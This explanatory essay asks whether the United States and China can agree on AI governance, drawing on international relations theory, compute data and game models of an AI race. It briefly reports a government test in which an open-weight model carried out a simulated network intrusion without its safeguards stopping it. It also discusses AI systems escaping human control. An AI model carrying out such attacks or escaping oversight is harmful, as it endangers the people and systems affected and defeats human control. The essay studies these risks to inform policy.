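# Is international AI governance feasible between rival powers? Shared incentives and the record of institutions

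## What international AI governance means and who would have to agree

International AI governance means the rules, commitments and bodies that two or more states use to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It can range from a regular meeting of scientists to a treaty with inspectors. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. The two are also strategic rivals, meaning that each treats the other's gain in power as a threat to itself. The question is whether two such states can agree on rules for a technology that both see as a source of power.

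Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that neither country can fully deal with the risks of AI alone, and recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent an accidental nuclear war because both thought it would be devastating. But Werbach adds that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are useful to armies and spies, and that neither government is likely to give them up. In September 2026, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both powers as voicing concern about the risks while racing to build stronger models. Some people conclude from these facts that the shared danger gives rivals enough reason to agree on limited rules (the argument from shared incentives). Others conclude that political will is too weak, and the record of international bodies too poor,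 for meaningful agreement at present (the argument from institutional failure).

### Harm that crosses borders

Regulating AI only at home leaves a country exposed, because someone can use a model built abroad to attack it.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by the end of that month. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, in any country, without the developer's knowledge. Two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether Kimi K3 could break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),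 the model completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, and the testers gave the model its initial access, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

Suppose a criminal in a third country runs such a model against a hospital in Ohio. Chinese law, not American law, governs how Moonshot trains or releases its models. A hospital in Wuhan also has a stake in how well American companies guard their models, because with their safeguards switched off, the most capable US models got further into the same network, completing 28.5 steps on average against 17 for Kimi K3.

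### Five degrees of governance

States can answer a danger like this with commitments of very different weight. In rising order of demand:

1. *Exchange of information.* Governments or experts tell each other what they know, and nobody promises to change anything. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Werbach cites, leading scientists from the United States and China discuss extreme risks from AI.
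2. *Voluntary principles.* States declare together how they mean to behave, without taking on a legal duty. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, issued such a declaration on the human genome in 1997. The literature review *International AI Institutions* includes it among the cases of "soft law" that might hold lessons for AI.
3. *Common standards.* States adopt the same technical methods, so that a test or certificate from one country means the same in another. ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, works this way.
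4. *Binding duties.* A binding agreement creates legal duties, whether or not anyone can enforce them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons, and it has no inspectors.
5. *Binding duties with checks and enforcement.* Here the agreement adds verification, which means checking that a state is doing what it promised, and some penalty for a breach. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a serious breach can go to the UN Security Council.

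The order is rough, since a government that tells a rival about a serious accident in its own laboratory may give away more than one that signs a page of principles. *International AI Institutions* sorts institutions by what they do instead, and some of its seven types, such as joint research or emergency response, could fall at almost any of these degrees.

What makes international AI governance feasible depends on the kind of agreement. Countries can exchange information if officials let their experts travel and talk. Voluntary principles need wording that both sides can accept. For common standards, engineers have to agree on the tests and regulators have to accept results from abroad. Werbach thinks the United States and China could do this for assessments of AI models, since both have already built their own. A binding treaty also needs domestic approval in each country, which in the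 United States means two-thirds of the Senate, and *International AI Institutions* notes that US policy has drifted away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements. The most demanding agreements would require each state to let a rival inspect some of its most valuable data centres, or to trust a third party to inspect them.

One analyst can call AI governance between rivals feasible, thinking of dialogues between scientists, while another calls it hopeless because Chinese inspectors will never be allowed into a data centre in Texas. Both may be right, since they disagree only if they mean the same degree of governance and the same period. The period matters because "impossible now" is a much weaker claim than "impossible".

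Reaching an agreement is also a different problem from keeping one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) anyone may use to train a model. Finke assumes the states are willing to sign, and asks on what conditions they should later loosen the cap. Even then, compliance is fragile. If no party has the technical means to shut down another's training, Finke expects states to comply mainly for fear of damaging their reputations. Finke also argues that leaders accepted nuclear inspections they would otherwise have refused, because they strongly believed that nuclear war might end humanity.

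### Depth

The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty can be binding and thoroughly inspected but have no depth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finke's cap applies to a state planning to use 100 units of compute to train its next model. A cap of 200 units creates a legal duty, and inspectors can certify that the state has met it, but the state does exactly what it had planned, so the depth is zero. A cap of 60 makes it give up 40 units. Finke observes that raising the cap far enough amounts to ending the agreement.

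Depth is therefore separate from the five degrees. A voluntary pledge to delay a model by six months, if the state keeps it, is deeper than a binding treaty that writes down existing practice. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done otherwise. For the same reason, a perfect compliance record is weak evidence of success, since the members may have promised only what they already intended to do.

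### Who would have to agree

The United States and China are the most important parties to an agreement. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but these two largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). If either stayed out, a worldwide limit on frontier AI would leave much of it uncovered.

Governments that sign an agreement would need the companies that train the models to comply, and this task differs between the United States and China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier leaders in the United States and a changing field of dozens in China. Washington would have fewer companies to supervise, but they are very powerful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned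 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the literal wording of any condition for loosening a cap, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose.

The states that control the chip supply chain are also important. Taiwan's TSMC makes the advanced wafers for the leading AI chips and does much of the packaging that joins processors to memory. Epoch AI treats high-bandwidth memory, in which South Korean companies lead, as the third critical component. Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of the machinery that chip factories need. These countries can make an agreement far easier or far harder to keep, because a state that cannot get chips cannot secretly train a very large model. IFP, a US think tank, attributes the bottlenecks in Chinese chip production to US and allied export controls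 on chipmaking equipment. Countries along the trade routes matter too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an analysis of trade records that are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

Most other states build no frontier models, so an agreement could begin without them, but it might not last if they stayed out. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so such a country could soon catch up with the members once it had the chips. Finke would therefore let a member leave at four months' notice.

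### The gap between the United States and China

What the United States and China would each accept depends partly on who is ahead, and by how much. The lead is usually measured by how many months a Chinese model takes to match a level that an American model has already reached. Between 2023 and early 2026 the delay averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests of ability into a single index. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. After Kimi K3 arrived in July, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, suggested that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a possible lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation,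 the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The gap between US and Chinese models can look tiny in test scores. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Stanford University's index put it at 2.7% in the spring, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives scores on Epoch AI's index of 163 for Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, and 158 for Kimi K3. The best American score rose by roughly ten points during 2025. At that pace, five points is about half a year of progress, and at a faster pace it is less. The gap also varies by task. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 attempts, while the strongest US models managed it in about 20.

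The American lead is far larger in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate rests largely on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker models.

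These shares are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute China has. Chinese companies also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI leaves out when it counts chips by owner. A treaty that capped compute would have to specify whether a chip counts against the country where it is located, the country whose company owns it, or the country whose company uses it.

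### Four kinds of forum

States can reach any of the five degrees of agreement in four kinds of forum, and each forum leaves out someone whose consent may matter.

| Forum | Who takes part | Example | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Every state that wishes to | United Nations | Taiwan, which has no UN seat |
| Regional | States in one part of the world | European Union | The United States, China, the Asian chip producers |
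| Like-minded | A small set of states that agree among themselves without waiting for the rest | G7 | China, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Two-country | Two governments | United States and China | Everyone else, including the chip producers |

A regional mechanism can make strict demands. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some practices outright, including "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour. *International AI Institutions* points out that clubs of like-minded countries, such as the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, can often move to policy sooner because their members already roughly agree. The review puts the G20 in the same category, but the G20 includes both the United States and China, so a small group is not always like-minded. Direct talks between the United States and China need the fewest signatures and involve the rivals themselves.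 Werbach gives the example of the commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike.

The four already exist side by side in AI governance. Scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies and agreements on one subject with no single authority above them.

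## The argument from shared incentives and the argument from institutional failure

Whether any of these forums could produce rules that bind both the United States and China depends on why states cooperate. Scholars of international relations have disagreed about that since the 1940s, and much of the reasoning in the two arguments about AI comes from their debate.

### Cooperating on tasks

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when many people were drafting plans for a world government. He thought such plans would fail because states would have to surrender sovereignty at the outset. He proposed that states begin with tasks they all needed done, such as running railways or controlling disease, and give each joint body only the powers its task required, so that nobody would have to settle who was sovereign. He expected war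 between countries to become less likely as their people came to rely on more of these bodies. Scholars call this theory functionalism.

The functionalist argument assumes that technical tasks can be kept separate from politics. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, faults him for implying that debates among experts can resolve political conflicts. American and Chinese engineers might well agree on how to measure a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, but their governments would never let engineers decide whether an army may keep a model with that skill.

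Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, made a more hard-headed case in *After Hegemony* (1984). He assumed that states are selfish and that no government stands above them, and asked why they still build so many international institutions. Drawing on economics, he answered that two parties who would both gain from a deal may still fail to make one, because each has to find out what the other wants, draft terms, watch for cheating and respond to it. A standing institution makes these tasks easier. It collects information about who is complying, and because the same states keep meeting there, a state that cheats today hurts its position in later negotiations.

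As an invented example, suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each of two states, but negotiating and monitoring it would cost each of them 12. Neither will sign, although both want what it offers. If an existing organisation cuts the cost to 3, each gains 7 and they sign. But lowering this cost will not produce an agreement if its terms would leave one state worse off.

Applied to AI, the argument from shared incentives runs as follows:

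1. Some dangers from AI threaten both the United States and China, and neither can deal with them alone.
2. For some tasks that would reduce these dangers, each country is better off if both take part, even after it counts what its rival gains.
3. Some of these tasks require little trust, because a country would gain little by cheating or because the other would notice.
4. Rivals take up such tasks once talking and checking are cheap enough.

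*Conclusion:* the United States and China will cooperate on some AI tasks without trusting each other or sharing values.

Werbach holds a version of this view. Both governments want advanced AI systems not to act in ways their makers did not intend, and neither wants terrorists to use them for mass harm. Werbach also lists areas where the interests of the two current governments happen to overlap. One is open-weight models, where joint research might find ways to trace which model a hostile group had used. Another is facial recognition. Both governments use it in law enforcement, so shared incentives could also lead them to cooperate against safeguards, by resisting foreign efforts to restrict such uses.

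Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that cooperation can do without trust. Xiao calls it unrealistic to expect the two countries to trust each other over AI. According to Xiao, Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a precondition for cooperation, whereas Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually. On the Chinese view, today's distrust would rule out cooperation on sensitive technology. Xiao thinks AI is changing that, because a system that escapes control can do harm regardless of borders and alliances.

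Xiao therefore recommends technical tasks that are not politically sensitive, such as exchanging information about AI accidents, agreeing on baseline safety principles for high-risk uses, and keeping a way to communicate in a crisis. An incident channel, a standing line for governments to warn each other of serious AI accidents or misuse, fits this description well. A government that receives a warning can check its own systems for the same fault without trusting the sender about anything else.

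### Starting with joint research

Some people would begin with cooperation below the level of governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, separates cooperation on policy, which Li thinks has collapsed, from cooperation on research, which grew over the same period. Li gives three reasons for the difference. Both countries face the same technical risks. AI had no mature scientific body like the UN's climate panel, so researchers were filling a gap. Many of the people involved had worked together before and kept in touch as they moved between institutes, companies and governments. Private foundations also paid for much of the work, so it did not depend on leaders' approval.

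Li concedes that the results rarely reach policymakers. Research may have survived because it required nothing of either government. An agreed glossary of AI terms is useful, but it doesn't require either government to change its behavior.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a stronger reason for starting with research. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, so each has a motive to share methods for keeping such systems under control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can share these methods on its own, without a treaty. But safety and power are sometimes hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow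 instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

### Why a rival's gain counts as a loss

Realists, a school of international relations scholars, think that competition for power sets narrow limits on all cooperation between states. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change, survival is each state's most basic motive, and each state plans rationally to survive. Under these assumptions, a state has to care how strong even its friendly neighbours are.

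Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but he argues that institutions reflect the interests of the great powers and have "minimal influence on state behavior". On this view, an AI treaty between the United States and China would record what the two already wanted to do, and would not restrain them once they wanted something else.

Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that Mearsheimer had expected NATO to risk breaking up after the Cold War and the European Community to weaken, but that both were now taking in new members. They objected that he had retreated to a general claim that was harder to disprove. In another reply, Ruggie pointed out that American leaders after the Second World War had supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification over the objections of realists at home. These are good points against the idea that institutions never matter, but they are less help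 with AI, because NATO and the European Union are made up of states that were already allies or partners.

Joseph Grieco, also a realist, identified the obstacle more precisely in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. Keohane's states ask how much they will gain. Grieco's states also ask how much the other side will gain, since it may turn the difference into power. Their concern is with relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself. Grieco wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

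*U = V − k(W − V)*

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between the two. Between close allies *k* is small, and between enemies it is large.

Suppose an agreement to share AI test results is worth *V* = 4 to the United States and *W* = 6 to China, and Washington subtracts *k* times the gap from its own gain. If *k* is 0, Washington values the agreement at 4 and signs. If *k* is 1, the value falls to 2, and Washington still signs. If *k* is 3, the value is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and Washington refuses an agreement that would have made it better off. The break-even point is *V*/(*W* − *V*), which here is 2. But if negotiators can redraw the agreement so that each side gains 5, the gap disappears and both value it at 5, however large *k* is.

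A concern for relative gains blocks agreements that benefit one side much more than the other, but not those that benefit both sides similarly. In AI, a channel for communicating about incidents benefits the United States and China about equally. A cap on compute does not, because the United States has far more compute than China. The same cap for both would require far larger cuts from the United States, while caps proportional to present holdings would lock in China's disadvantage. The problem is worst when there are only two main rivals, because a state with many competitors can offset losses to one with gains against the others.

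Xiao favours cooperation but describes the same obstacle. Although the two countries share many worries about AI, each proposal first has to pass a political test of whether it would help the other side.

### Gridlock

Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young offered a different explanation for failure in *Gridlock* (2013), one in which even well-meaning states get stuck. They argued that international cooperation had become harder partly because it had worked. Post-war institutions helped trade and travel to grow, new powers to rise, and countries to depend on each other more. This produced four difficulties:

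- *More powers.* An agreement now needs the consent of more governments, with more varied interests.
- *Inertia.* Old institutions keep their old rules. The UN Security Council still gives vetoes to the main victors of 1945.
- *Harder problems.* Issues now reach deep into domestic policy, where compromise costs governments more.
- *Fragmentation.* Many bodies cover the same subject, and none has clear authority.

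The Gridlock account doesn't require hostility between any two states, so it could be right about world trade or public health and still explain little about the United States and China. Grieco's account could be right about those two countries without telling us much about world trade.

### Why AI agreements might be impossible for now

The argument from institutional failure combines rivalry with weak institutions. In its strongest form it runs:

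1. A meaningful AI agreement has to limit what the United States and China do at the frontier, and somebody has to be able to check that they comply.
2. At present, neither country expects to gain enough from such an agreement to make up for the advantage it would lose and the secrets it might expose.
3. No international body can compel them, and other states lack the leverage to persuade them.
4. Governments change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate, so terms that suit them at the start will not suit them at the end.

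*Conclusion:* meaningful agreement is impossible at present, and will remain so unless some event changes what the two countries want.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues call binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". They argue that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty, since it can regulate them at home whenever it likes. China, in their account, cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to model weights and training. The United Nations cannot overrule either country, and because it seeks consensus, its agreements tend to include only what the least willing member will accept.

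The paper adds two further barriers. The first is that companies have far more money and knowledge than the officials who supervise them. The paper compares an industry estimate of $527 billion for big cloud companies' investment in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union allocated to implementing its AI Act. The second is that governments no longer share trusted ways of settling facts, so they would argue endlessly about what a model can do and whether anyone had broken the rules.

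The spending figures are not very persuasive, because building AI would cost far more than supervising it even under an excellent regulator. The claim about American incentives is weaker still. Washington can regulate American companies without a treaty, but it needs Beijing's help with models that Chinese companies release. The Chatham House argument about secrecy is stronger, because a check that reveals how a frontier model works could erase its owner's lead.

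Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which calls it nearly impossible to make agreements before the most powerful systems arrive. Leicht thinks many advocates mistakenly treat AI governance as a coordination puzzle that a clever enough design could solve to everyone's satisfaction. Leicht sees no such design, because no major AI power has much reason to offer terms the others could accept.

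On incentives, Leicht agrees with the Chatham House paper that Washington wants little from other countries on AI. Leicht also observes that earlier agreements on civil technology mostly worked without exposing information important to national security, whereas AI inspections probably could not avoid exposing it. Engineers have made checking more feasible, but a deeply suspicious government may still refuse to rely on the results.

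Leicht next argues that governments differ greatly in how important they think AI is, citing their reactions to an American rule that sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. A government that believed AI would decide its future should have fought hard over its tier. But India did not do everything it could to stay out of the middle tier, and the European Union barely protested when the rule divided its members. This evidence is useful because it concerns what governments did rather than what they announced. However, some governments may have seen little reason to use political capital fighting the rule because they expected Washington to withdraw it, as it later did.

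The European Union began its AI Act as technical consumer law. When AI became a matter of economic strategy, ministers and heads of government took over from officials and reopened compromises already made, and the law nearly failed. Leicht expects the same in any long negotiation about AI. But the Act did pass, with help from a parliament and courts that Washington and Beijing do not share. The danger is smaller for a short agreement that the parties can revise than for a treaty that settles many questions at once.

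The Chatham House paper grants that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and Leicht expects many small agreements in response to particular shocks. Werbach, on the other side, does not expect either power to give up AI tools that its army or spies value. The disagreement is therefore mainly about measures between a scientists' meeting and an inspected treaty, such as mutual acceptance of safety tests, an incident channel that governments actually use, or a modest limit on frontier AI.

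### Conflicts of interest and defects of institutions

An international effort may fail because of what states want or because of flaws in the body that was supposed to help them. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes, using terms from *Beyond Gridlock*, a book by Hale, Held and others. "First-order" problems come from politics among states with no government above them. Each state is unsure what the others intend and whether anyone will enforce an agreement, and in AI each also hopes for an economic and military advantage. "Second-order" problems are defects in institutions, such as outdated rules or overlapping mandates. For example, four international bodies work on AI standards, and companies can choose whichever suits them.

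The two kinds of problem need different remedies. In the earlier example, two states wanted an agreement worth 10 to each but faced costs of 12, and a better institution solved the problem. Reform will not help if either state would be worse off under the agreement itself. The two problems also make each other worse. Roberts and colleagues note that institutions can ease rivalry by giving states a framework and a place to talk, so rivalry does more damage when institutions work badly.

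It is often hard to tell from the outside whether weak incentives or weak institutions caused a failure. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. Perhaps the governments never cared much, or perhaps they would have done more if UNESCO had had the money to help them or if ignoring the recommendation had carried a penalty.

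Roberts and colleagues observe that a few powers hold most of the capacity to build and regulate AI, so agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Public health requires agreement among far more parties. For frontier AI, the crowding that Hale, Held and Young describe is therefore a smaller obstacle, and rivalry is a larger one. This makes the disappointing record of large global bodies weaker evidence about an agreement between the United States and China than it first appears, so the case for pessimism has to rest mainly on the rivalry itself. Roberts and colleagues consider both kinds of problem significant but "not insurmountable".

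### Impossible, or too expensive?

Leicht's essay opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race to build warships. According to Leicht, reasonable arguments had failed to stop the race for years, and it ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more naval power. Leicht takes this as a warning against expecting agreement before incentives change. But the earlier failures showed only that governments were unwilling to accept the terms at the time. An observer who concluded in 1920 that the naval powers could never agree would have been wrong within two years.

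A defender can fairly answer that the argument only concerns the present, and Chatham House's wording is careful on this point. If no government will accept the drawbacks of an agreement before the dangerous systems arrive, the agreement might as well be impossible. But this needs a forecast of how quickly those drawbacks will change, which a list of past failures does not provide. One drawback is the risk of exposing secrets during inspections, which better technology might reduce. Others depend on how serious leaders believe the danger to be, and the Chatham House paper itself predicted that governments would give AI more attention within two years.

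The record of international institutions is also a biased sample. States tend to bring them problems they could not solve alone, so a high failure rate partly reflects how hard the cases were. Agreements that require little of states bias the record the other way, because they succeed easily.

The argument from shared incentives may still be wrong, because a common danger does not guarantee that any particular agreement is worth what each country gives up for it. Two countries can both fear a catastrophe and still prefer to take the risk if each believes the other would use a pause to get ahead. The claim that each side comes out better off even after counting its rival's gains needs evidence for each cooperative task, and advocates of cooperation more often assume it than show it.

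### Political will

The common explanation for the absence of AI agreements, a lack of political will, is circular if the only evidence of that lack is the absence of agreements.

Political will can serve as a cause only if we can observe it beforehand, for example in how much time a leader gives to the subject, how much money a government sets aside, or what it has given up at home. Leicht's evidence about the chip tiers is an attempt to do this. The Chatham House paper also improves on the slogan by explaining the reluctance: American companies resist costly rules, China guards its training methods, and smaller countries want access to AI more than they want to regulate it. Once we know these things, "will" adds little. The paper also says that a crisis can "generate political will", which makes will a result of circumstances.

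Still, individual leaders sometimes make a difference. Li points out that climate cooperation between the United States and China depended on support from the top, and shrank sharply when Donald Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The physical danger to both countries had not changed, so national interests alone cannot explain the decline. A different leader was now judging those interests. If AI works the same way, an election can alter the prospects for an agreement without any change in the technology or the balance of power. That supports the pessimists' view that cooperation is fragile, but undermines any claim that its absence is permanent.

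### Does talk of a race cause the failure?

Both arguments so far have taken the rivalry as given. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the way politicians and companies talk about AI helps create the deadlock. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. This belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than careless development takes away.

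Abiri rejects all three, emphasizing that any lead is short-lived. Chinese models do trail by only months, but it is harder to say whether a lead that short matters. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly, in which case a short lead might become decisive. Leaders who believe this will not be reassured by evidence that leads are short.

Abiri describes a loop that hinders international agreements. If leaders see AI as a race, each fears that a binding limit would hold back their own country more than its rival, so they sign vague statements instead. Both countries keep accelerating, and each cites the other's progress as proof that the race is real. In Grieco's terms, talking about AI as a race raises *k*. In the example above, Washington accepts the test-sharing agreement when *k* is 1 and rejects the same agreement when *k* is 3.

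Abiri offers some evidence for this, quoting American senators and several AI companies that use competition with China as an argument against strict rules. Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri admits that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because Beijing makes policy behind closed doors.

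Rendall and colleagues place more of the responsibility on the United States. They find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could push it into one. But according to Abiri's own sources, Xi Jinping was already telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, several years before the surge in race talk that Abiri dates to 2022. Both can be true if China is competing hard for AI's economic and military benefits without racing towards superintelligence. In that case, changing the race language would remove only part of the rivalry.

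American policies also don't follow the race story consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Companies that would save money under looser rules also have a reason to oppose regulation whether or not China is catching up. Race talk probably makes agreement harder than the underlying interests alone would, but it probably did not create the conflict. A clean test would need a period in which leaders stopped talking about a race while the balance of power stayed the same.

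### What each argument predicts

Many familiar events fit both arguments. Neither gives us reason to expect American inspectors in Chinese data centres soon, and both can explain a summit that ends in a vague declaration. Both also imply that allies will agree more easily than rivals. The predictions below are more useful because they differ between the two arguments. They concern how governments behave, since meetings between scientists could continue whichever argument is right.

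| Question | Argument from shared incentives | Argument from institutional failure |
|---|---|---|
| When do the United States and China make new commitments? | In calm periods too, once a task is clear and cheap to carry out | Only after a disaster or another shock changes what they want |
| On which subjects do they agree? | Those where both gain about equally, even if each has to change its behaviour | Those where neither has to change its behaviour |
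| What happens when relations get worse? | Governments keep up the work that protects them both | Governments suspend it, or keep only meetings that cost them nothing |
| What happens if checking becomes cheap and exposes no secrets? | They accept some limits that they had refused before | They still refuse, because the limits themselves would cost them power |
| Do small agreements lead to deeper ones? | Yes according to Mitrany; Xiao's more limited version does not require it | No, they stay shallow or lapse |
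| What happens when one side pulls ahead? | It keeps agreements that still benefit it, even if its rival benefits too | It abandons any agreement that slows it down or helps its rival catch up |

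## Game models of a race between two AI powers

Whether the United States and China could keep an agreement depends partly on how each government ranks the possible outcomes of a race. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, researchers represent those rankings as numbers and work out which choices they imply.

Suppose each country can either restrain itself, by holding back its most capable AI, or race. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented and measure only how much a government likes each outcome. The first number in each cell is for the United States.

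| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### A single round

If Washington expects Beijing to restrain itself, racing gives Washington a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If it expects Beijing to race, racing gives it 1 instead of 0. Racing is therefore better whatever Beijing does, which makes it a "dominant" choice. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

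Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is stable because neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. Promises can't make mutual restraint stable, because a government that believes its rival's promise gains even more by racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes what it describes as the usual explanation for why nobody stops, which is that each developer would like to but the others would carry on.

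### When racing endangers both countries

These payoffs leave out the shared danger. Suppose that whenever at least one country races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20. The expected loss is 20*q* for each country, including one that restrained itself. Racing alone is now worth 5 − 20*q*, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. When *q* is above 0.1, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

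Mutual racing stays stable too. If Beijing is going to race anyway, Washington faces the danger whatever it does, and it still gains 1 by racing. With *q* = 0.2 the payoffs are:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| **The United States races** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing will restrain itself. By restraining itself, Washington gains 2 if Beijing does the same and loses 1 if Beijing races, so restraint is worthwhile when 2*p* is at least 1 − *p*, or when *p* is at least one in three. At *q* = 0.15 the required chance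 is one in two, and at *q* = 0.3 it is one in five.

The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer creates a 20% risk and two create more than 25%, the added risk outweighs the 1 that Washington gains by joining the race. Restraint is then Washington's better choice whatever Beijing does.

Several scholars think the stag hunt describes AI better than the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system, so a state that puts its survival first should prefer joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then mutual racing, and last restraint while the rival races, which is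 the same order as in the second table.

Models from RAND, a US research organisation, also suggest that the outcome of a race depends on the values chosen for the inputs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is a prisoner's dilemma for only some input values and a coordination problem for the rest, as Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*.

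The stag hunt only partly supports the argument from shared incentives. It shows that two selfish countries can both want restraint and keep to it. Xiao and others say that cooperation can do without trust, but in a stag hunt each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Washington could get that confidence without relying on Beijing's goodwill, either from inspections or from seeing that Beijing is just as frightened of the technology.

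### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, in which case both states lose *C*. If *C* is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

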